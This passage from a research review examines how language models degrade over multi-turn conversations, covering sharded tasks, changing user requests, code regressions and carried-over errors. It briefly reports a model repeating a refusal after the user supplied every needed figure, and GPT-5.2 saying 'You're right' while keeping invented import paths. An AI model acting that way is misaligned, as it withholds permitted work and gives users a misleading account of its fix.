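| Shards with repetition (snowball) | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Shards with a final recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The recap recovered roughly half of the loss. If the best attempt still counted, the recap could only add successes, which would mean it rescued about 32 per cent of GPT-4o mini's failed conversations and 43 per cent of GPT-4o's. It would be hard to use in practice because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Repetition at every turn is more practical but recovered less. The paper puts this recovery at 15 to 20 per cent of the loss, which fits the figures for GPT-4o, but those for GPT-4o mini imply 31 per cent.

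GPT-4o barely improved when researchers told it in the system prompt that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2, with a gain of about 7 points on code and a loss of 6 on software tools.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Models choose words partly at random, so ten runs of the same task can give different results. If the runs have scores $S_1, \dots, S_N$, three measures summarise them:

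$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

Laban and colleagues calculate three measures for each task and then average each measure over tasks. $P$ is average performance, $A$ (*aptitude*) is a near-best score, and $U$ (*unreliability*) is the gap between the near-best and near-worst scores.

Averaged over the 15 models, aptitude fell from about 76 with a single prompt to 65 with shards, while unreliability rose from about 24 to 50. The paper concludes that models mainly lose reliability, with only a minor loss of aptitude.

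For right-or-wrong tasks, however, these measures behave oddly. Suppose a model attempts one task ten times and we sort its scores from lowest to highest. Under linear interpolation, a common way to calculate percentiles, the 90th percentile lies a tenth of the way from the ninth score to the tenth, and the 10th percentile lies nine tenths of the way from the first score to the second. This gives:

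| Right answers in ten runs | Average performance | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One extra failure, from nine right answers to eight, raises unreliability from 10 to 100. Six more failures then change neither measure.

The paper doesn't give its method for calculating percentiles. Its worked example gives an aptitude and an unreliability of 100 for tasks with six or seven successes in ten, which agrees with the table. Another example lists an average unreliability of 60, but the paper's definition gives 50. Other methods can move the jump, for example to between nine and ten successes, but they don't remove it.

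Suppose that a model's chance of success on every task falls from 95 to 60 per cent. Over ten independent runs, its expected aptitude stays at about 100, while its expected unreliability rises from about 12 to about 96. On the four right-or-wrong tasks, then, a general decline in success would produce a large rise in unreliability with little loss of aptitude. That pattern is weak evidence that models keep their ability and lose only their consistency.

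The measures show that models could still solve most of the tasks in some runs. If splitting the tasks into shards had made some impossible and left the rest unaffected, aptitude would have fallen sharply and unreliability would have stayed low. The finding supports the paper's advice to users whose conversation has gone wrong, which is to ask the model to list everything they have told it so far and then paste that list into a new chat.

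### Two shards and zero temperature

Splitting a task over just two turns was enough to lower performance. The researchers took 31 tasks with eight shards each and merged the shards into fewer, larger messages. When GPT-4o got a task in two messages instead of one, its aptitude fell from 100 to 87 and its unreliability rose from 19 to 49. The researchers say the number of pieces matters little beyond two. But between two messages and eight, GPT-4o's unreliability rose further, to 71, and its near-worst score fell from 38 to 19. The tasks were unusually complex, so splitting a simpler request in two might not lower performance.

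They also varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At zero, a model always picks the most probable next token, though small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the result. With a single prompt, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. With shards, it fell only from 41.0 to 29.7, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. One different word in an early reply can change what the user sends next, which makes later turns differ even more.

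### Do newer models still lose performance?

Laban and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 627 sharded tasks from the same six families on five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They set the temperature to zero and scored the final answer instead of the best attempt.

| Model | Drop from single prompt to shards, in points out of 100 |
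|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 22.4 |

The two newest models' scores fell the least, but still considerably. Grok 4.5 had the best single-prompt score but not the smallest drop. Scores on database queries and calls to software tools fell sharply in all the models, while scores on summaries fell least.

The two studies' results are not directly comparable. GPT-4o's drop works out at about 28 points in the earlier study and 19 in this one, even though this one scores only the final answer, which is stricter on the sharded version. Differences in the set-up can therefore matter more than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Luna.

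Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, on conversations that begin with a vague request. A simulated user asks, for example, when the next big game is, and the model has to find out which sport and team the user means before it looks up the answer. The user then makes two follow-up requests. The best model fulfilled 69.6 per cent of individual requests but all three in only 39.8 per cent of conversations.

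That second figure is less bad than it sounds, because a model that fulfilled 69.6 per cent of requests would complete all three only 34 per cent of the time if success on each were independent of the others. All nine models did worse on the follow-ups than on the first request, and Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7 to 68.6 per cent. But the follow-ups are different requests and may be harder, so, as Gholami and colleagues acknowledge, the fall doesn't isolate the effect of conversation on performance.

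None of these studies includes the most capable models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much of the drop remains in those models.

### Systems that look up documents

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they reply, so splitting a question over several turns also changes what they search for. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, adapted the sharded method to 750 questions that require several facts, such as when the *Real Housewives* series set in a certain state's largest city began. They tested ten models in 1.5 million conversations, with seven search methods and with no search.

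Scores measured how many words the model's answer shared with the correct one. They fell by 5.1 points on average, or 11.7 per cent, when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3 per cent when it used only the latest message.

The list control separates the part of this loss caused by rewording the question as shards from the part caused by spreading those shards over turns.

| Search method | Loss from rewording | Further loss from spreading over turns | Total |
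|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Matching exact words (BM25) | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Comparing meaning (dense retrieval) | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| Extracting names, then searching a graph (HippoRAG) | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

A negative figure means that scores partly recovered when the shards came one at a time, because each turn gave the system another chance to search. Averaged over the seven search methods, rewording lowered scores by almost 6 points, while spreading the shards over turns raised them by a little over half a point. The average loss with search therefore came from the rewording, whereas in Laban and colleagues' results rewording had little effect.

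Conversation still seems to lower scores, though the repeated searches hide the effect. When a system found all the necessary documents in both formats, it scored 11.6 points lower with shards.

The results also weaken the claim that multi-turn conversation mainly harms reliability. Without search, near-best and near-worst scores fell by about the same amount, 4.0 and 3.8 points, and unreliability didn't change. With search, unreliability rose from 13.4 to 19.7 while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points, much as in the earlier study. Handa and Azad report using linear interpolation, with five runs per question.

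Recaps worked better here, but only with some search methods. For the three methods that first extract names or keywords from the question, a final recap recovered 92 to 123 per cent of the loss when the search used only the latest message. For the other four, it recovered 7 to 39 per cent.

### Code that stops working

A model can also break working code when it responds to a new request. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six models 542 Python tasks, each followed by the same seven requests for changes. These included rejecting invalid input, accepting numbers written as text and making the code faster. Each request told the model to preserve what it had already built. After every turn, the researchers reran the original tests.

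| Model | Tests passed at turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 6 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 75.9% | 74.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.6% | 80.4% | 78.5% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 84.5% | 63.5% | 61.8% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 49.5% | 66.5% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 77.5% | 24.7% | 56.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 49.5% | 47.4% | 31.6% |

In 40 to 73 per cent of tasks, depending on the model, the code passed fewer tests at the end than at the start. In a sample of 384 failures, most came from new code that conflicted with old behaviour, such as an input check so strict that it rejected valid input. Only about a fifth came from the model losing track of earlier context.

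The paper says that models rarely repair in later turns what they have broken. This holds for four models, but between turns 3 and 6 Qwen3 regained 17 percentage points and DeepSeek R1 Distill regained 32. Both evidently fixed many of their errors without anyone pointing them out, though their performance later fell somewhat.

Since the tests cover only the original task, they would not detect a model that removed a feature added at turn 4. The researchers also ran each conversation only once, so they could not measure unreliability.

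Ma and colleagues also tried a simple form of repair. If new code passed fewer tests than the previous version, the software showed the model the last working version and let it try once more. This raised DeepSeek V3's final score from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent and Llama's from 31.6 to 47.3 per cent. Part of the gain was to be expected, because the software chose between versions using the same tests that the researchers used for scoring. Programmers with good tests could do the same, but there are no comparable tests for a task such as planning a holiday.

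### Real patients' follow-up questions

Simulated users make controlled comparisons possible, but real people ask less tidy questions. For *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected conversations between patients and verified medical professionals from a Reddit forum. They gave five models the patients' questions, one at a time, from 238 of these conversations. GPT-4o compared each reply with the professional's and scored it 0, 50 or 100.

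The researchers then repeated the test with the professionals' answers in place of the model's earlier replies. If the model's own mistakes had caused its decline, this change should have improved its performance.

| Model | First question | Third question | Third question, after professionals' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
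| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

All five models did worse on the third question than on the first. Replacing their earlier replies with professionals' answers didn't restore their scores. Three models did even worse, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by a statistically significant amount. Later questions therefore seem to be harder in themselves. The professionals' answers, which averaged 62 words compared with 386 for GPT-5's, may also have given the models less to build on.

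Munnangi and Savage also measured how often one wrong answer followed another. GPT-5's next answer was wrong 38.6 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3 per cent of the time after a fully correct one. They call this error propagation, but some conversations may simply be harder throughout, as with the clusters of corrections in WildChat. The test with professionals' answers suggests that this difference in difficulty explains much of the gap.

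The consistency score is 100 minus the average gap between a model's best and worst answers in each conversation. Llama was the most consistent model, at 63.9, compared with 51.5 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 had a higher average score, 65.0 compared with Llama's 42.2. Llama varied less mainly because it seldom gave a fully correct answer.

### What a direct measure of repair would record

These studies measure how good the answers are, from which we can infer little about repair. A model that misunderstands 40 per cent of its users and never corrects itself would end up right 60 per cent of the time, and so would one that misunderstands 80 per cent and corrects half of those cases.

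A direct measure would follow each misunderstanding from the turn where it begins. It would record:

- **Turns until someone notices.** If nobody notices before the conversation ends, the case should stay in the data. Leaving it out would make repair look faster than it is. The Lisbon misunderstanding began at turn 1 and went unnoticed through turn 6, so the entry would be "not noticed within five further turns".
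- **The share of misunderstandings fixed.** A fix should count only if later replies keep to it. The record should also show who raised the problem, since a model that depends on the user to find every error is less useful than one that finds some itself.
- **False alarms.** These are questions or corrections when nothing is wrong. If they went uncounted, a model that queried every message would seem ideal.

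To measure false alarms, researchers would need conversations with no misunderstanding as well as conversations with a known one. They could plant an ambiguity at a chosen turn, as in the Lisbon message, and pair that conversation with a matching one in which the user writes "600 euros each".

One of Handa and Azad's conversations shows what a record of repair could add. When the user first mentioned *The Real Housewives*, Llama 3.3 70B gave the starting dates of the New York and Atlanta series and asked which city the user meant. The test also required a definite answer, and the model wrongly chose New York. Two turns later, the user supplied the missing clue and the model correctly chose Atlanta. Under the best-attempt rule, this conversation gets the same full marks as one where the model guessed Atlanta by luck. A record of repair would show that the model started the repair at turn 2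 and completed it with the user at turn 4.

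## When the user changes the request

A later message can alter a task without repairing any misunderstanding. Once the Lisbon model has written its first plan, the user might do any of three things:

- **Add a missing detail.** "One of us is vegetarian." The user hadn't mentioned this before, and the model had no reason to assume it.
- **Correct a misunderstanding.** "No, 600 each." The request is the same as before, but the model misread it.
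- **Change a request that the model had understood.** "We've saved a bit more, so make it 900 each." The model had correctly planned for 600 each, and its plan was right until now.

Only the correction is repair, but all three messages leave part of the transcript out of date. The steak restaurant no longer suits everyone, or the hotels are now cheaper than they need to be. The model has to work out which parts of the old plan still hold. Unlike a bigger budget, a correction also gives the model a reason to recheck its other guesses about what the user meant.

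Changes of mind seem to be much rarer than complaints, at least in programming. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents, and used language models to label them. They classed the user as a "mind changer" in 4.6 per cent of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0 per cent of other sessions. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7 per cent of turns. The "mind changer" figures probably miss some changes, because each session received only one label. The figure for turns includes complaints about broken code as well as misread requests.

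### Building a conversation backwards

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned problems with known answers into conversations that end at the original problem, so the usual automatic check still works on the last reply. The earlier messages differ from the original in three ways. In a *reveal*, the user holds back a detail until later. In a *revision*, the user first gives a wrong value, such as New York, and later replaces it with the right one, Brooklyn. In a *switch*, the user starts with a related task, such as finding a restaurant, then moves on to booking a table.

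The revisions mostly read as slips ("Wait, I need to correct that"), so conversation analysts would call them self-repair rather than a change of mind. In either case, the model should use the new value and drop the old one.

The researchers tested nine models on conversations with two changes of each kind, spread over up to seven user messages. On maths, every model scored 16 to 22 points out of 100 lower than when it received the original problem in one message. Losses ranged from 3 to 23 points on database queries and from 3 to 21 on web search. On software fixes, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 2 points and DeepSeek V3.2 lost none, while the scores of GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero. These zeros are poor evidence of misunderstanding, because several agents, including GPT-5.1, used up their 100 tool calls per turn. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers had doubled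 that limit for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6.

The table shows GPT-5.5's scores when the user makes each kind of change twice.

| What the user does | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States everything in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Reveals details later | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Revises values | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Switches tasks | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
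| Does all three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

GPT-5.5 lost at most 4 points when the user revised a value. It lost far more on maths and database queries when the user switched to a different request, perhaps because the user mentions only what is new. In one conversation, the user asks for a list of female customers born before 1950 in one district, and then writes "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count." All three filters still apply, but the instruction to list the customers does not. The web search results fit the pattern less well, since late details alone lowered the score more than all three changes together. Part of this may be chance, as there were only 100 search questions.

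Conversation length alone did not cause the loss. With three changes, GPT-5.1 scored 87.0 per cent on maths over four messages and 87.5 per cent when the user repeated earlier messages to bring the total to seven. With six changes over seven messages, it scored 82.0 per cent.

Tack and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on conversations of this kind, using reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct final answer. In fewer than 50 training steps, its score on maths problems that changed during the conversation rose from 64 to 76 per cent, while its score on problems given in a single message stayed about the same.

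### Ideas the user drops

Users also suggest changes and then decide against them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, built a benchmark called Intent-Eval to see whether models go back to the original request. It contains 414 tasks adapted from those of Laban and colleagues, with the same gradual release of information. In one task, a chef buys 4 bags of onions that weigh 50 pounds each and cost $1.50 a pound, so the bill is $300. Once the user has given the number of bags, the conversation continues in one of four ways:

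1. The user goes straight on to the weight and price.
2. The user first asks two questions that change nothing, such as why the number of bags matters.
3. The user suggests 2 bags and then accepts the change, which makes the bill $150.
4. The user suggests 2 bags and then rejects the change, which leaves it at $300.

The researchers also put each task into a single message, with and without a proposed change. The table gives average accuracy for eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and several small open models.

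| | One message | Spread over turns |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Questions that change nothing | not tested | 51.0% |
| Change suggested and accepted | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Change suggested and rejected | 84.2% | 47.4% |

Models scored 90.9 per cent when a single message stated the new value, so the changed tasks were not harder in themselves. By far the largest loss, 36 points, came from spreading the task over turns, before anyone suggested a change. Part of that loss may be specific to the set-up. Five of the eight models, from Gemma 4 26B to Claude Sonnet 5, scored 42 or 43 per cent on database queries spread over turns, which suggests that something limited them all.

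An accepted change lowered performance by 5.5 points in conversation, but two harmless questions lowered it by 4.4, so most of the loss from an accepted change may come from the interruption. A rejected change lowered performance by 8.1 points, clearly more than the questions did.

In the single-message versions, the model has no earlier reply to mislead it. Accuracy still fell by about 6 points when the message included an accepted change and by 8 when it included a rejected one, so an old answer in the transcript can't be the only cause. The odd wording may have contributed. In one message, the user adds, as a "last minute thought", that the chef bought 2 bags, and then tells the model to ignore it, which people rarely do with the facts of a maths problem.

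Chen and colleagues then examined tasks that a model solved without interruption but failed after the user suggested a change. The rejected value appeared in 60 per cent of these new errors when the user rejected the change, and the replaced value appeared in 31 per cent when the user accepted it. In one case, a worker earns $0.80 per task, the user suggests $0.90 and rejects it, and GPT-5.6 Luna calculates with $0.90 anyway. These percentages may overstate the confusion because they cover the model's whole reply, which might mention a value only to dismiss it, and the researchers give no matching count for correct replies.

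Repeated suggestions lowered accuracy further. In four open models, it fell from 47.6 to 32.2 per cent after one rejected change and to 26.8 per cent after four. Four rounds of harmless questions lowered it to 39.5 per cent, whereas repeated messages did no harm in Tack and colleagues' experiment. A question such as why the number of bags matters may prompt the model to start solving a problem it has only partly seen.

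### Training on the request that still applies

The same researchers propose Intent-OPSD, a self-distillation method that trains a model to match its own outputs under an easier presentation of the task. The *student* and *teacher* start as identical copies of the model. The student receives the whole dialogue and generates the final answer. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, receives the complete task in one message, with the original value if the user rejected the change and the new value if the user accepted it.

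At each token $t$ of the student's answer, the student and the teacher each give a probability distribution for the next token, $p^S_t$ and $p^T_t$. Training adjusts the student to reduce the average difference between them over the $n$ tokens of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{JS}\left(p^S_t,\, p^T_t\right).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The table gives average accuracy for four open models, before training and after two kinds of training. Ordinary fine-tuning used the teacher's written answers as examples.

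| Condition | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 46.1% | 55.6% | 59.4% |
| Questions that change nothing | 42.7% | 51.8% | 55.6% |
| Change accepted | 41.0% | 43.0% | 50.9% |
| Change rejected | 31.5% | 39.1% | 38.6% |

Intent-OPSD raised overall accuracy from 40.3 to 51.1 per cent. But accuracy rose more in uninterrupted conversations than in those with a rejected change, so the gap grew from 15 to 21 points. The method mainly taught the models to handle tasks spread over several turns, and less to ignore an idea the user had dropped. The training conversations also used the benchmark's own messages for suggesting and rejecting changes, so gains with real users could be smaller.

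### Length, changes and a final restatement

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested longer dialogues with a benchmark called IntentFlux. Its simulated user adds, deletes and replaces requirements before asking for the answer. The researchers included only those withdrawn requirements that would change the grade if a model still obeyed them. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, fully solved 58 to 64 per cent of 125 tasks when one message gave the final request, but only 18 to 26 per cent in the hardest dialogues.

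To check whether dialogue length explained the drop, the researchers gave Qwen3.5 122B the whole task at the start, followed by messages that changed nothing. It scored 73.4 out of 100, close to the 77.8 it scored with a single message. When the requirements changed over the same number of turns, it scored 46.9. The exception was maths, where it scored 66.7 whether or not the requirements changed.

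This control rules out length as the main cause, but it doesn't isolate the effect of changes of mind. The changing dialogues also reveal parts of the task gradually, which lowers scores even when the request stays the same. The size of the gap is uncertain because the same model scored 24.0 and 36.7 on medium-difficulty dialogues in other runs in the paper.

In a second setting, Qwen3.5 122B used working tools for tasks such as deliveries and travel bookings. Its partial-credit score was 69.7 when the user stated the request once and 59.4 when the user made a series of changes. When the user restated the final request after the changes, the score was 72.0. The model fully completed 19 per cent of tasks in each of the three cases.

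### Missing a change, or failing to act on it

A model may go wrong after a change because it didn't register the change, or because it did but still works from the old request. One way to tell these problems apart is to give the model an exact statement of what the user now wants, which should fix the first but not the second. Both benchmarks include a test like this.

| Model and task | After the changes | With the current request restated | Original single message |
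|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, database queries after task switches | 65.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3.5 122B, mixed tasks in IntentFlux | 36.7 | 54.9 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.5 122B, deliveries and bookings | 59.4 | 72.0 | 69.7 |

The restatement recovered two thirds of the loss in the first test, less than half in the second and all of it in the third. Failure to register changes therefore probably accounts for much, but not all, of the loss. The tests don't fully isolate this cause, because a restatement might also help a model that had registered the change but given it too little weight.

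Tack and colleagues had GPT-5.1 state the user's current request after each message in the maths conversations, and the results also suggest that it misses some changes. It stated the request correctly 96 per cent of the time with two revisions and 82 per cent with two switches. Its final answers were right in 96.5 and 87.0 per cent of cases respectively, so wrong answers were about as common as wrong statements of the request.

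Simpler memory tests show how old values interfere with recall of new ones. *Unable to Forget* (2025) gave models a series of values that replaced one another and asked for the latest. With few updates, the errors were mostly values from just before the last one, but as updates increased, they came from further back. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), all 39 models had more trouble recalling new values after old ones than old values after new ones, and more than 97 per cent of the wrong answers carried no sign of uncertainty to warn a user. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) found that agents that keep their own notes also lost accuracy on facts that had changed, such as where a user lives. Training helped, but larger models and larger memories did not.

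Other models register a change but don't act on it. Lin and colleagues found that models acknowledged a clarification but left the code unrevised. Web agents do this too. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, by revising the user's request while the agents were browsing. Immediately after a revision, the agents acted appropriately in 67 to 69 per cent of cases, but this only weakly predicted whether they would meet the revised requirements. Claude met 68 per cent of them when its immediate response was appropriate and 63 per cent when it wasn't. In one case, an agent worked out that a cheaper option now qualified and then chose a more expensive one.

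Work done under the old request may be part of the reason. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let coding agents read the full history of a request before writing any code. On average, the agents succeeded 78.8 per cent of the time with a direct request and 78.7 per cent with histories that repeated, split, replaced or cancelled requirements. In 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct request, it failed with at least one of the four histories. Chance could explain much of this, because an agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on every version would fail at least one of four about 34 per cent of the time.

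Although old instructions and old work can both cause trouble, starting again made things worse in *DynaRev*. When the researchers combined all the instructions into one up-to-date request and let the agent carry on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score rose from 64.7 to 71.8. When they also cleared its history and reset the browser, the score fell to 52.5 because the agent had to repeat useful work. After a change of budget, the Lisbon user could likewise restate the whole request: "We now have 900 each, for three people and four days, and one of us is vegetarian. Keep whatever still fits."

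## Why an early error stays in the conversation

How far a long conversation goes wrong depends on how often errors enter it and how often somebody repairs them. Even a conversation with few errors can go wrong, because an unrepaired error stays in the transcript, and the model bases its next reply on that transcript.

### Errors and repairs over twenty turns

A simple model shows how the two rates combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not measurements. Suppose that at each turn, a conversation that is on track goes wrong with probability $e$, and one that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability $r$. The chance $P_t$ that it is wrong after $t$ turns is then

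$$P_t = (1-r)\,P_{t-1} + e\,(1-P_{t-1}).$$

The first term covers conversations that were already wrong and stayed wrong, and the second covers those that have just gone wrong. If every conversation starts on track, so that $P_0 = 0$, this gives

$$P_t = \frac{e}{e+r}\left(1-(1-e-r)^t\right).$$

| Chance of going wrong per turn ($e$) | Chance of repair per turn ($r$) | Wrong after 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
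| 5% | 0 | 64% |
| 2.5% | 0 | 40% |
| 5% | 5% | 44% |
| 5% | 30% | 14% |

Without repair, halving the error rate only delays the buildup of errors. The chance that the conversation contains an uncorrected error is still 40 per cent at turn 20 and 92 per cent by turn 100. With the original error rate and a 30 per cent chance of repair at each turn, it levels off at about 14 per cent by turn 10.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long a task a model can finish if it never repairs its errors. A model that gets each step right with probability $p$ gets through $t$ steps without an error with probability $p^t$. At 95 per cent accuracy per step, that probability falls below one half at step 14, and at 97.5 per cent, at step 28.

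The illustration overstates how well repair works because it gives every error the same chance of being fixed. Suppose half of new errors are obvious and have a 60 per cent chance of repair at each turn, while the other half, like the Lisbon budget, are never repaired. The average chance of repair is still 30 per cent, but the chance of being wrong after 20 turns rises from 14 per cent to 41 per cent.

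The model also leaves out how much each error matters and the risk that a user's challenge turns a right answer into a wrong one. In the model, a repaired conversation is as likely to go wrong again as one that has never had an error, even though the old error is still in the transcript.

### Carry-over in real chats

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of models repeating faults from their earlier replies. In one, a user asked GPT-5.2 for code to chart data with UMAP, a method for showing complex data in two dimensions. The code measured distances with the Jaccard metric, which suits yes-or-no data. The user later wrote "Use TSNE instead", referring to another such method. GPT-5.2 rewrote the function but kept the Jaccard setting, which the researchers say is incompatible with the t-SNE software it used. When they hid the model's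 earlier replies, its new code left the setting out.

An error can also carry over after the user explicitly corrects it. Another user told GPT-5.2 that its code for a charting library was wrong and pasted in the correct form. The model replied "You're right" and corrected the function names, but it still imported the functions from locations it had made up.

In a third example, a small model, Qwen3 4B, received a maths problem one piece at a time. John can use 80 per cent of an 80-foot tree, cuts that part into 4-foot logs, makes five planks from each log and sells each plank for $1.20. The correct answer is that he earns $96. When the model knew only the tree's height, it invented a diameter of 10 inches and calculated a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. Each of its next four replies built on that volume, and the last gave John's earnings as $97.80.

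The wrong answer came from an arithmetic error, since the volume should have been 43.6 cubic feet. Huang and colleagues blame the invented diameter, but the diameter cancels out when the model divides the volume of usable wood by the volume of a log. The guess did harm because it added an unnecessary calculation, which the model got wrong.

To estimate how common carry-over is, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 WildChat conversations. It flagged carry-over in 104 replies (14.3 per cent), spread across 59 conversations (39.3 per cent). Of the flagged replies, 39 followed the assumptions or structure of an earlier reply instead of the user's latest message, 30 reused wrong code, and 27 repeated false statements.

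These figures are rough. The researchers told Haiku to flag only clearly harmful cases and reviewed some of the flagged cases by hand, but they don't report how many flags were mistaken or how many cases Haiku missed. The flagged replies were also concentrated in fewer conversations than chance would predict. If 104 flagged replies had been spread at random, they would have affected about half the conversations. Lasting errors would produce this clustering, but so would some conversations being more difficult than others.

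### A test with filler text

Huang and colleagues tested whether the length of a transcript alone could cause these faults. For each of the 96 flagged replies in the three largest groups, they replaced all the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, using Wikipedia passages or, for the coding cases, random code. GPT-5.2 then replied again, and Haiku flagged none of the new replies.

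The fall from 96 cases to none is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test could hardly have come out any other way. Carry-over means repeating something harmful from an earlier reply, and a random Wikipedia passage doesn't contain the false claim or faulty code that the model had repeated. GPT-5.2 might have made just as many mistakes of other kinds, which this test would not have counted.

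The test also lacks a control, because the researchers report regenerating the flagged replies only with the filler, not with the original history. A model's replies vary between attempts, and Haiku's judgements may too, so some of the 96 would probably have come back clean even with the original history. If half had, the filler could account for only 48 cases. The result is consistent with carry-over but adds little evidence for it.

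One of the new replies did contain an unprompted repair, in which GPT-5.2 wrote that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", described them as unrelated garbage, and apologised. So the model can question its own earlier turns, at least when the fault is obvious. A wrong but plausible budget is much harder to spot than a Wikipedia passage in an unrelated conversation.

### Replaying conversations without the model's replies

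*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that includes the missing control. The paper is mainly about a training method, but this experiment used the model before that training. The researchers took sharded conversations that the model had already completed and had it write the last reply again, either with all its earlier replies in the transcript or with them deleted. The user's messages were the same in both conditions.

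The last column of the table gives the scores of Qwen2.5 7B, the paper's main model, when it received the whole task in a single prompt.

| Task | Replies kept | Replies deleted | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to software tools | 16.75% | 54.45% | 82.2% |
| Maths | 60.20% | 78.01% | 89.1% |
| Database queries | 38.18% | 43.22% | 61.2% |
| Python code | 74.39% | 79.88% | 84.8% |

Deleting the replies recovered more than half the gap on tool calls and maths, but only about a fifth on database queries. These shares are approximate because the single-prompt scores come from a separate evaluation with a slightly different scoring procedure. On Python code, the gain was nine problems out of 164, which could be due to chance.

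This is much stronger evidence than the filler test because the researchers changed only the model's earlier replies, so those replies must have caused the difference. Huang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction on 103 sharded maths problems, where hiding the earlier replies recovered part of the loss.

A response that is defensible at first can also carry over into turns where it is wrong. In one of the tool-call conversations, the user asks for a company's net profit margin and gives its net income. The model replies that none of the available functions match, which is defensible because the function also needs the total revenue. When the user then supplies the revenue, the model gives the same reply word for word. It repeats it twice more, including at the end, when it has every figure it needs. The model seems to have carried over the habit of declining to answer.

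Deleting the model's replies also shortens the transcript and leaves something close to a list of requirements. Laban and colleagues found that models do almost as well with such a list as with a single prompt. Deletion removes correct work too, but this does little harm in a sharded task, because the user's messages contain every fact needed for the answer. It could do more harm in a real conversation, where some of the needed facts may appear only in the deleted replies.

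### When real users' chats lose their history

Huang and colleagues tested shorter histories on 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 exchanges from the public collections WildChat and ShareLM. Four models, from Qwen3 4B to GPT-5.2, answered the users' messages with different amounts of the earlier conversation. GPT-5 then compared each reply with one written from the full history, for quality and for staying on topic.

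The table shows for how many of the four models the shorter history was about as good as the full one, or better.

| What the model read before the current message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages without the replies | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

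A shorter history could be clearly worse and still count as "about as good", as long as the confidence intervals for the two win rates were no more than 10 percentage points apart. The judge was a model, though it agreed with one of the researchers on quality in 74 of 80 comparisons.

Much of the success of shorter histories has little to do with carry-over. In these conversations, 36.4 per cent of the later messages were new requests that needed no history, such as a question about Wes Anderson after one about Christopher Nolan.

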